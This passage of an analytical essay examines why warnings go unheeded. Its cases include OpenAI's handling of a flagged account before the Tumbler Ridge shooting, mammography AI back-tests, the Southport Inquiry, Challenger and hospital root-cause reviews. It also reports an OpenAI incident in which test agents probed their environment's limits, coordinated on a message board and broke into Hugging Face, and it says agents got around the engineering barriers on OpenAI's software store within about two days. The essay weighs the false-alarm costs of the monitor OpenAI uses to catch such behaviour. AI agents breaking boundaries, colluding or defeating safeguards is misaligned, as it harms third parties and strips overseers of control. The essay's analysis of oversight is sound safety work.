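| Accounts flagged for violence around June 2025, and how many of them staff debated | How much this account stood out |
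| How often employees urged a report to the police | How much weight their advice deserved |
| Accounts that OpenAI reported under the old rule | Whether it treated similar accounts alike |
| Users in debated cases who later hurt somebody | The predictive value at the stage where managers decided |
| What the police did after earlier reports | The benefit B |
| What happened to harmless people whom OpenAI reported | The cost C |

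The public facts are consistent with staff having debated 20 accounts like this one in a year, or 2,000. Suppose one of those users went on to kill. With 20 accounts, the chance of harm would be about 5%, just above even the stricter threshold in the worked example, and keeping quiet would be hard to defend. With 2,000, it would be 0.05%, below both thresholds.

The 200 referrals allow a rough check on the new rule. At that pace, OpenAI makes about 800 a year. If only one of them stopped an attack like the one at Tumbler Ridge, the rule would be worthwhile as long as the other 799 needless police contacts together did less harm than eight deaths and some 25 injuries. Many people would accept that trade, but nobody outside OpenAI and the police knows how many attacks, if any, the referrals have stopped.

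On the evidence so far, the old rule looks too narrow, and outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's managers applied it correctly. Altman's apology for not alerting the police, which DW quotes, doesn't settle either question, since a company can regret a decision that followed its rules.

Canada's AI Safety Institute or the lawsuits against OpenAI could produce the missing numbers. In April, the institute had access to all of OpenAI's protocols and was working on a report, according to CityNews' *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). It could judge the rule from the protocols, but it would need case counts to judge the decision. The lawsuits could force disclosure if they survive OpenAI's motion to dismiss. The family of a wounded 12-year-old filed a claim in March, and witnesses to the shooting filed 30 more around the start of September. British Columbia's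 premier blamed the new suits on OpenAI for leaving mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

OpenAI has published more useful figures about another detector, a classifier for images of child sexual abuse that it released in November. In early tests with partners, the classifier flagged 48% fewer images while finding the same number of abusive ones, and its flags were twice as likely to be right, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT*. These figures are consistent, since finding the same number of abusive images with 52% as many flags makes each flag about 1.9 times as likely to be right. The predictive value itself can't be calculated from them, and could have risen, for example, from 5% to 10% or from 45% to 87%. But the figures show that a company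 can report on false alarms without revealing anything about its users.

### OpenAI's back-test of its monitor

After an incident, companies often announce that their new system would have caught it. OpenAI claims that if its current monitor had been running in July, the security team would have been alerted more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The monitor scans the agents' reasoning and actions for signs such as deception, cheating or attempts to get around safeguards.

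This is a claim about sensitivity, based on one incident. OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate in the sections where it describes the monitor and makes this claim. Suppose the company runs 100,000 agent tasks a week. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the monitor would page staff about 1,000 times a week by mistake. If each page took half an hour to check, that would be 500 hours of work, and staff would soon learn to dismiss the pages. A rate of 0.01% would mean ten pages and five hours of work. The claim could be true at either rate, but the monitor would be much use only at the lower one.

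False alarms are especially disruptive under OpenAI's new procedure. If the teams paged about a serious alert can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. This is a good rule if false alarms are rare, but if they are common, it will stop a lot of legitimate research and staff will feel pressure to clear alerts quickly.

False alarms may well be common in tests like ExploitGym. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these tasks were a significant factor in leading agents to probe the limits of their test environment. A monitor that alerts someone whenever an agent probes those limits would catch the July agents early, along with many others that probed briefly and gave up. OpenAI would have to decide whether alerts about the agents that gave up count as false alarms, since those agents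 were misbehaving too.

Another of OpenAI's back-tests is even weaker. The company writes that the filters it uses for customers, which block dangerous hacking requests, would have flagged the high-risk ExploitGym output as unsafe. They no doubt would have, but ExploitGym is a hacking test, and OpenAI had deliberately left such filters off so that the agents could hack. A filter that flags nearly every run in a hacking test has a sensitivity and a false-alarm rate both close to 100%, so it can't distinguish an agent attacking its assigned target from one attacking Hugging Face.

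For an extra day's notice in July to help, the person paged would also have had to stop the run, and the staff alerted on 27 June did not stop it.

OpenAI could make its claim much more convincing without a new experiment. It could freeze the current monitor, run it on every agent task from April to July, and publish how many times a week it would have paged someone. It could also run the monitor on incidents that its designers didn't use. The break-in at Australia's Medicare portal would be a good candidate if the designers had not studied it.

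### Running AI on old mammograms

Research on breast screening includes some much better back-tests. Some women are diagnosed with cancer after a clear mammogram but before their next screening. Doctors call these interval cancers, and researchers can run an AI system on the earlier mammograms to see whether it would have flagged those images.

Many of these studies have the same weakness as an accident inquiry, because they start from the women who fell ill. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) examined the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. Radiologists judged that 37 of the cancers (31%) might have been missed, and found nothing abnormal in the other 82 mammograms even in retrospect. A sample like this can show how often AI flags the cancers, but not how often it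 flags healthy women.

A flag can also be right by accident. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* covers 46 interval cancers. The AI marked the true site of the cancer in 16 cases and a different place in 11. Counting all 27 as warnings would credit the system with 11 marks in the wrong place. The radiologists who reviewed the images knew that the women had developed cancer, and classified 8 of the 46 as plain misses. They might have found fewer if they had reviewed the images mixed with those of healthy women, without knowing the outcomes.

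The number of cancers that AI "would have caught" also depends on how many women the clinic is willing to call back. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* summarises a 2021 Swedish study of 429 interval cancers. Counting every cancer that got the highest risk score, showed at least minimal signs and was correctly located, AI could have reduced interval cancers by 19.3%. The reduction was 11.2% when the threshold recalled 4% of women, and 4.7% when it recalled 1%.

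*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) avoids the main problem by including women who stayed well. Its researchers ran Google's mammography system on 115,973 mammograms from five British screening services and followed the women for 39 months. The system flagged 25% of the interval cancers. It also flagged 5.7% of the women without cancer (a specificity of 94.3%), compared with 4.8% for the first radiologist to read each image.

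The published detection rates and sensitivities imply that about 17 women in 1,000 had cancer. From these figures a reviewer can work out roughly what a flag meant:

| Per 1,000 women | AI | First radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged | 9.3 | 7.5 |
| Women without cancer flagged | 56 | 47 |
| Predictive value | 14% | 14% |

The AI found more cancers, and its flags were about as reliable as the radiologist's. For each true flag there were six false ones, so recalling every woman it flagged would be worthwhile if finding one cancer matters more than avoiding six needless recalls. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes that a needless recall can cause anxiety and lead to invasive procedures, but most people would probably accept six of them to find one cancer.

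Suppose a woman with an interval cancer sues, and her lawyer shows that today's AI flags her old mammogram. The flag is some evidence that the image looked suspicious, because the system flagged interval cancers about four times as often as women without cancer. But it also flagged more than one in 20 of the women without cancer, and it missed three quarters of the interval cancers. To judge how much the flag should count against the radiologist, a court would need to know how many women had mammograms that the AI flagged and radiologists cleared, and then stayed free of cancer in the following years. The court could also ask several radiologists to read her mammogram blind, mixed in with those women's mammograms.

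The British researchers then ran the system on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites as they came in, without letting it affect anyone's care. The scores differed from those on the old images, and the researchers had to reset the threshold for flagging a case. So even when a back-test on old records includes a false-alarm rate, that rate can be wrong for new cases.

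## Explaining why nobody acted and choosing corrections

After deciding that a warning deserved action, reviewers still have to explain why nobody acted. Organisations tend to respond to every ignored warning with more training and another alert. Training doesn't help if a nurse never received the warning, nor does another alert help a nurse who understood the first one but had no authority to stop anything.

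| What happened to the warning | Evidence that identifies it | Correction that fits |
|---|---|---|
| It never arrived | The sender's log has no matching entry at the other end, or the person who knew told nobody | Repair the route, or give people somewhere to report |
| It arrived but nobody read it | A delivery record, and no sign that anyone opened the message before the harm | Send it to one person on duty, ask for an acknowledgement, and pass it on automatically if none comes |
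| Somebody read it as noise | Notes that explain it away, and a long run of similar warnings that staff dismissed | Reduce the false alarms, or decide in advance how many small warnings force a review |
| Somebody understood it, but it belonged to nobody | Referrals that go round in circles, and different answers when reviewers ask who was in charge | Give one person the duty and the power to act |
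| Somebody weighed it and set it aside | A record of the options and of the decision | Change the rule, or the information that reaches the person deciding |

Reviewers need to work out why nobody acted on each candidate warning separately, because a single incident often includes several kinds of inaction. If the records can't show which kind occurred, the first correction is to improve the log.

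### Warnings that nobody received or read

On 29 July 2024, a 17-year-old murdered three girls at a children's dance class in Southport, in north-west England, and injured eight other children and two adults. The Southport Inquiry (2026), chaired by the former appeal judge Sir Adrian Fulford, examined what schools, police, health services and social workers had known about him. It calls him only "the perpetrator" or AR.

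Some warnings never reached anyone who could act. In November 2019, The Acorns School kept a record of the websites the attacker had visited on its computers one day, including a news article about a school shooting. No police force received the record until after the attack. In the week before the attack, his parents learned that he was secretly collecting deadly weapons, but they told no agency because they didn't want him taken into care or custody.

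These two failures to share information need different corrections. The police could have obtained the browsing record by asking for it more persistently. A better system for sharing data between agencies would not have got the parents to speak, because they had a strong reason to keep quiet.

Another warning did arrive but, like Knight Capital's emails, sat unread. When he moved to Presfield High School in March 2022, The Acorns School sent information about him, but Presfield did not access it until after the attack, more than two years later. A simple correction would be an admissions system that can't complete a transfer until a named member of staff confirms they have read the file.

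### Warnings that people read as noise

Drug alerts are the best-studied example of warnings that people read and dismiss. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (Felisberto and colleagues, 2024) pooled earlier studies and found that clinicians override about 90% of drug interaction alerts.

Many of those overrides are correct. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly et al., 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. Researchers judged between 29% and 100% of the overrides appropriate, depending partly on the type of alert. An override rate alone is therefore weak evidence of carelessness.

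Wong and colleagues (2018) also looked at what happened to the patients. Their *Prospective evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support over-rides in the intensive care unit* covers 2,448 overridden alerts, and they judged about 82% of the overrides appropriate. Actual or potential harm from the drug followed 16.5% of the inappropriate overrides and 2.7% of the appropriate ones, or roughly 74 and 55 cases. So in more than four out of ten cases of actual or potential harm, the override had been judged appropriate.

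If most overrides are appropriate, the correction is to remove or narrow the alert. If most are inappropriate, the alert may be good, and reviewers should look at how it appears on screen, how busy staff are and whether they can do what it recommends.

People can also come to treat a real danger as noise. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (Vaughan, 1996) describes how this happened at NASA. Two rubber rings sealed each joint in the space shuttle's boosters, and the designers had not expected hot gas to damage them. After the second flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one. They tested the rings, concluded that a ring could lose more material than that and still seal, and noted that it had a backup. When erosion appeared again, it was within the range they had already accepted. In 1985 gas burned through a first ring and damaged the second. NASA then imposed a formal constraint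 on launches, but waived it for every flight that followed.

Vaughan called the gradual acceptance of damage to the space shuttle's O-rings the normalisation of deviance. On her account, the managers who launched Challenger in January 1986 against their engineers' advice had mostly followed NASA's rules. Each small decision had looked reasonable beside the one before it, and nobody had compared the latest damage with the original design. A series of signed approvals in which the acceptable limit keeps moving is evidence of this kind of inaction. Staff were already examining the O-rings closely, so telling them to be vigilant would not have helped. It might have helped to set a limit before the first flight that the people responsible for the launch schedule could not waive.

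NASA's managers also lacked comparison cases. The night before the launch, the engineers argued that cold made the damage worse, but their charts showed only flights with damage, and one of those was in warm weather. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster later added the undamaged flights and found damage on three of the twenty flights at 66°F (19°C) or above, and on all four at 63°F (17°C) or below.

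### Warnings that belonged to nobody

The Southport Inquiry's most important conclusion concerns ownership. In October 2019, when he was 13, the perpetrator told police that he had taken a knife to school about ten times and would have used it. In December 2019 he went back to that school with a knife and a modified hockey stick, intending to kill a pupil, and attacked a different pupil at random. The inquiry found that from then on the agencies had enough information to conclude that he posed a high risk to others.

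His case then went through a "merry-go-round of referrals, assessments, case-closures and 'hand-offs'". Lancashire's police repeatedly considered their part complete once they had referred him to a hub that coordinates child safeguarding, and the hub did not routinely tell them what happened next. Social workers moved his case down to a voluntary family support service, which closed it several times although its work had achieved little or nothing. A forensic mental health team closed its case without a structured assessment of the danger he posed to others. In a statement to Parliament, the Home Secretary listed five police calls to his home and three referrals to Prevent, the British programme that tries to stop people being drawn into terrorism.

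The inquiry asked the agencies' senior witnesses to say who had been responsible for managing his risk, and got no consistent answer. Only the youth justice service accepted even partial responsibility, for assessing his risk during a court order that lasted about a year. Reviewers of an AI incident could ask everyone who received an alert the same question.

The agencies' official duties help explain this. Child protection and family support exist mainly to protect a child from harm, and Prevent deals with terrorism. A child who was dangerous to others but had no clear ideology was outside the main duties of all three. Many staff could therefore have done their jobs properly and still left nobody responsible for the risk, although the inquiry also found that several did not do their jobs properly.

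### Warnings that somebody weighed and set aside

Prevent officers considered and closed the perpetrator's case after each of the three referrals. The inquiry concluded that all three referrals should have gone to a multi-agency panel, based on the information the officers should have had.

The boy had claimed that he only looked at the same material as other students. The browsing record at The Acorns School would have shown that this was false, but the officers did not have it. A reviewer who examined only the officers' reasoning might recommend training in judgement, when they also needed that record. Prevent's remit may have mattered too, because officers who ask only whether a child is being drawn into terrorism can answer correctly and still miss that he wants to kill a classmate.

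OpenAI's on-call staff made a comparable decision on 27 June 2026, when they let the test continue despite the agents' message board. The company has not published their reasons. If they lacked the authority to stop the test, nobody was responsible for acting on the warning. If they had the authority but thought the behaviour was normal for a hacking test, they read the warning as noise. If they recognised a danger but judged the test worth the risk, they set the warning aside. OpenAI would need a different correction for each explanation, and it could probably find out which one applies by interviewing a few people.

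### How the Southport Inquiry dealt with hindsight

Merseyside Police (2025) raised the problem of hindsight in its opening statement, asking the inquiry to judge decisions in their proper context. Counter Terrorism Policing (2025) said its officers had worked hard and in good faith. It added that Prevent is voluntary, and that nobody could say whether the boy and his parents would have accepted its help.

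Much of the reasoning in the inquiry's chapter of main findings guards against hindsight bias, though the chapter doesn't discuss the bias separately. It bases its conclusion about December 2019 on the information available then. It also relies on warnings people gave before they knew the outcome. On 4 December 2019, The Acorns School told a police officer by email that the boy might "fall through the cracks" and that there was "potential for a serious incident". A week later, he attacked a pupil at his old school.

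In March 2022, police found him on a bus with a knife, and he told them that he had wanted to stab someone. They did not arrest him. The inquiry noted that two probationary constables who knew very little of his history had essentially been left to deal with him. It mainly criticized the systems that had failed to inform them.

Its claims about what would have happened otherwise vary in strength. An arrest on the day of the bus incident would probably have led to a search of his home, where police could have found the seeds he had bought to make ricin, a poison. This is fairly convincing because police can search a home without the family's cooperation. The broader claim is that proper arrangements from December 2019 would very likely have prevented the attack. That depends on what a new agency would have done over four and a half years, which is much harder to know.

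The chapter gives no figures on how many other children carried knives, threatened to use them and never killed anyone. The finding that nobody took responsibility for the risk doesn't depend on such figures, since it would be true even if the child had been harmless. But whoever designs the new agency will need them to estimate its caseload and how many of those cases would be false alarms.

### Ranking the corrections

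RCA2, the hospital procedure described earlier, ranks corrections by how much they rely on people remembering to do the right thing. The US Department of Veterans Affairs developed the ranking, using ideas from industrial safety.

| Strength | Examples in RCA2 | Example for an ignored warning |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Redesigned rooms or equipment, simpler processes, devices that make the wrong action impossible | The activity stops unless somebody approves it |
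| Intermediate | More staff, software improvements, checklists, fewer distractions, training with simulations | Software passes an unanswered alert to a second person |
| Weaker | Training, new policies, warnings, double checks | A memo reminds staff to read their alerts |

A forcing function, or forced stop, is the clearest example of a strong correction. For instance, requiring the driver to press the brake before a car will shift out of park works equally well for tired and careful drivers. RCA2 recommends that every review produce at least one correction from the top two levels. It places warnings on the lowest level, so adding another alarm after one was ignored is one of the weakest corrections.

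The ranking is based mostly on engineering experience, with few trials to support it. It rates corrections only by type, not by whether they fit the kind of inaction that occurred or how soon they can be made. A strong correction achieves nothing if it addresses the wrong kind of inaction, and sometimes a weak one may be all that somebody can do by the next morning.

The British government's response to Southport includes both weak and stronger corrections under this ranking. According to Westminster Brief, ministers told the Commons that they had introduced mandatory training for the officers who assess Prevent cases, and that a senior officer must now approve the closure of a case. Training and double checks are both weak corrections. The Home Office's *Government Response to Phase 1 of the Southport Inquiry* (2026) includes stronger guidance on sharing information when pupils change schools.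 That is a policy, and it won't cover what happened at Presfield unless it also requires the new school to read the file. Two-step age checks for knife sales are stronger, because a sale that fails the check doesn't go through.

The main finding has no correction yet. The inquiry deferred the question of which single agency should take charge of children who pose a high risk to others until its second phase, which is expected to report in spring 2027. Meanwhile, a government taskforce is studying who should be responsible.

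### What hospital reviews recommend and whether harm falls

Hospitals have done root-cause analyses for decades, so researchers can count their results. *Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg and colleagues, 2017) examined eight years of reviews at one American academic hospital. *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?* (Hibbert and colleagues, 2018) covered the public health system in Victoria, Australia, from 2010 to 2015. *Risk Controls Identified in Action Plans Following Serious Incident Investigations in Secondary Care* (Peerally and colleagues, 2024) covered three years at a British hospital organisation.

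| Study | Reviews | Corrections proposed | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kellogg and colleagues | 302, of which 106 proposed solutions | 731 | The most common were training (20%), changes to a process (20%) and reinforcing a policy (15%) |
| Hibbert and colleagues | 227 | 1,137 | 8% strong, 44% medium, 48% weak |
| Peerally and colleagues | 126 action plans | 822 | 74% weak |

In Victoria, 72% of the reviews contained no strong recommendation. In the British plans, the weak corrections were typically aimed at individuals even when investigators had found an organisational problem, and about 15% of the contributing factors had no correction. Kellogg and colleagues also found that the same types of event kept happening at their hospital despite repeated reviews.

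The likely reason is that a review team can order training by itself within a month, while redesigning a ward takes money and the agreement of people outside the team. In an earlier essay, *The problem with root cause analysis* (2017), Peerally and colleagues listed other weaknesses, including investigations of uneven quality, poor feedback to staff and "the problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a failure that none of them has to correct it.

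There is little evidence that root-cause reviews reduce harm. *How Much of Root Cause Analysis Translates into Improved Patient Safety* (Martin-Delgado et al., 2020) covers 21 studies, only two of which showed to some extent that the reviews had made patients safer. Most of the studies didn't measure harm afterwards, so this doesn't prove that the reviews are useless.

A single hospital usually couldn't measure whether a correction reduced accidents. If a certain accident happens twice a year on average and a correction cuts that to once a year, the hospital would need about 24 years of records before the change and 24 after to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual standard of statistical significance. Hospitals have to pool their data to find out within a reasonable time.

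The Department of Veterans Affairs runs enough hospitals to do this. After reviewing many inpatient suicides together, it produced a checklist for finding and removing dangerous features of psychiatric wards, such as fittings that a patient could use for hanging. Watts and colleagues (2012), in *Examination of the Effectiveness of the Mental Health Environment of Care Checklist*, reported that suicides on these wards fell from 2.64 to 0.87 per 100,000 admissions after the hospitals adopted it. There was no comparison group, so something else may have contributed. Still, the case supports the ranking, because the hospitals changed the wards themselves instead of telling nurses to watch more closely.

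### OpenAI's corrections on the same scale

OpenAI announced dozens of changes after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The table ranks the changes most directly related to the ignored warnings. The ranking is based on RCA2's categories, which OpenAI does not use.

| Change | Status in OpenAI's August report | Strength | Kind of inaction it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers that set which behaviour staff must escalate, by severity | In development | Weaker as a written rule, intermediate if software escalates the alert | Read as noise, or set aside |
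| Named owners for the response, and rules on who may pause or restart a test | Planned | Weaker on paper, stronger if software refuses a restart without the owner's approval | Belonged to nobody |
| Automatic termination if nobody answers a page | In development | Stronger | Unread |
| Wider monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions | Partly in place | Intermediate | Never arrived |

Automatic termination, the strongest change, would have made no difference on 27 June, because it works when nobody answers and staff did answer that day. The triggers are much more relevant to what staff decided that day. OpenAI intends them to cover attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents, and the responders had found both. A rule requiring the responders to escalate might have alerted the leaders who, by OpenAI's account, did not know about the message board in early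 July.

OpenAI could strengthen the triggers with little effort. Its 30-minute rule for serious alerts still depends on staff to pause the activity. The software could instead pause the run after 30 minutes unless somebody recorded a reason to continue. This would cover both the alerts that nobody answers and the ones that staff can't resolve. When staff let a run continue, reviewers would also have a written reason, which they lack for the June decision.

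OpenAI's report describes the ownership change as identifying the teams that must take part, but doesn't promise to name a person. The new paging rule already involves safety, security and research staff, and each team might assume that another is dealing with the alert. OpenAI also plans to clarify who can approve restoring a system after an incident, which could be the most valuable part of the change, given the unexplained restart on 7 July.

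Strong corrections can also fail. In early July, OpenAI repaired its software store with engineering barriers, but agents got around them within about two days. OpenAI now plans several independent layers of defence, so that breaking one doesn't open the rest.

### The cost of another alarm

After a missed warning, making the alarm more sensitive seems the most obvious correction. The detector in the earlier example checks 100,000 cases, of which 100 are harmful. After an incident, its owners might lower the threshold for flagging a case.

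| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 90% | +10 points |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 10% | +5 points |
| Harmful cases flagged | 80 | 90 | +10 |
| False alerts | 4,995 | 9,990 | +4,995 |
| Predictive value | 1.6% | 0.9% | −0.7 points |

The change adds about 500 false alerts for each extra harmful case it catches, so it is worth making only if catching one more harm matters more than avoiding 500 needless interventions. The average across the whole new system is 111 false alerts for each true one, so relying on it would greatly understate the false alerts added to catch the last ten harmful cases.

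Even this assumes that staff keep checking every alert with the same care. If they have time for only the original 5,075 and choose them at random, they would open about half of the alerts and find about 45 harmful cases, compared with 80 before the change. If the software sorted the alerts by score, staff could open the same 5,075 as before and still find 80.

Attention seems to fall as alerts multiply. Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system*. The chance that a clinician accepted a reminder fell by about 30% with each additional reminder during the same patient's visit. An organisation that wants to add an alarm should therefore first find one to remove, or show that staff have time for the new total.

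### Who checks that a correction worked

Under RCA2, one person with the authority to act is responsible for each correction, and the review team attaches a measure to it. Somebody else must be able to check the measure and find that it wasn't met. This is possible with "In a random sample of 50 transfers each quarter, a named teacher confirmed reading the file before the pupil's first day in at least 48", but not with "Staff will be more aware".

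The checker has to establish separately that the organisation made the change, that the change works when tested, and that harm fell. Organisations can easily exaggerate the first. For example, OpenAI's report lists its measures under the heading "Changes made", although several are still in development.

Testing a correction is often quick. OpenAI could check automatic termination by sending fake alerts at random hours, telling staff not to answer, and seeing whether the run stops. If it stops in all of 60 drills, the true failure rate is likely below about 5%, by the rule of three. An auditor could check ownership by picking 30 open cases, asking every agency involved who is in charge, and counting the cases in which they all give the same name.

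Whoever checks a correction should not be the person who made it or that person's manager. OpenAI reports that an internal group of safety leaders and a committee of its foundation's board have reviewed its measures. The committee is somewhat independent, but neither is an outside body that could publish an unwelcome result.

For Southport, the Home Office tracks progress for the government. Of the inquiry's 67 recommendations, 30 are for central government, 27 are for other organisations, and ten are questions for the second phase. The government has accepted all those addressed to it. It has promised the inquiry regular updates and a full written update before the second report in spring 2027, but will cover the 27 for other organisations only "as far as possible". The Home Office is also responsible for policing and Prevent, so it will partly be tracking its own work. The inquiry is better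 placed to check independently, as long as it asks whether the changes work as well as whether they have been made.

Checks also have to continue after public attention fades. NASA redesigned the booster joints after Challenger, and they did not cause another disaster. But nobody kept checking whether NASA had broken its habit of getting used to danger. Pieces of insulating foam kept breaking off the shuttle's fuel tank and hitting the spacecraft, and managers came to treat this as a maintenance problem. In 2003, 17 years after Challenger, damage from a piece of foam destroyed Columbia and killed its crew of seven. The accident board found that NASA had again grown used to a danger that its own design rules prohibited.
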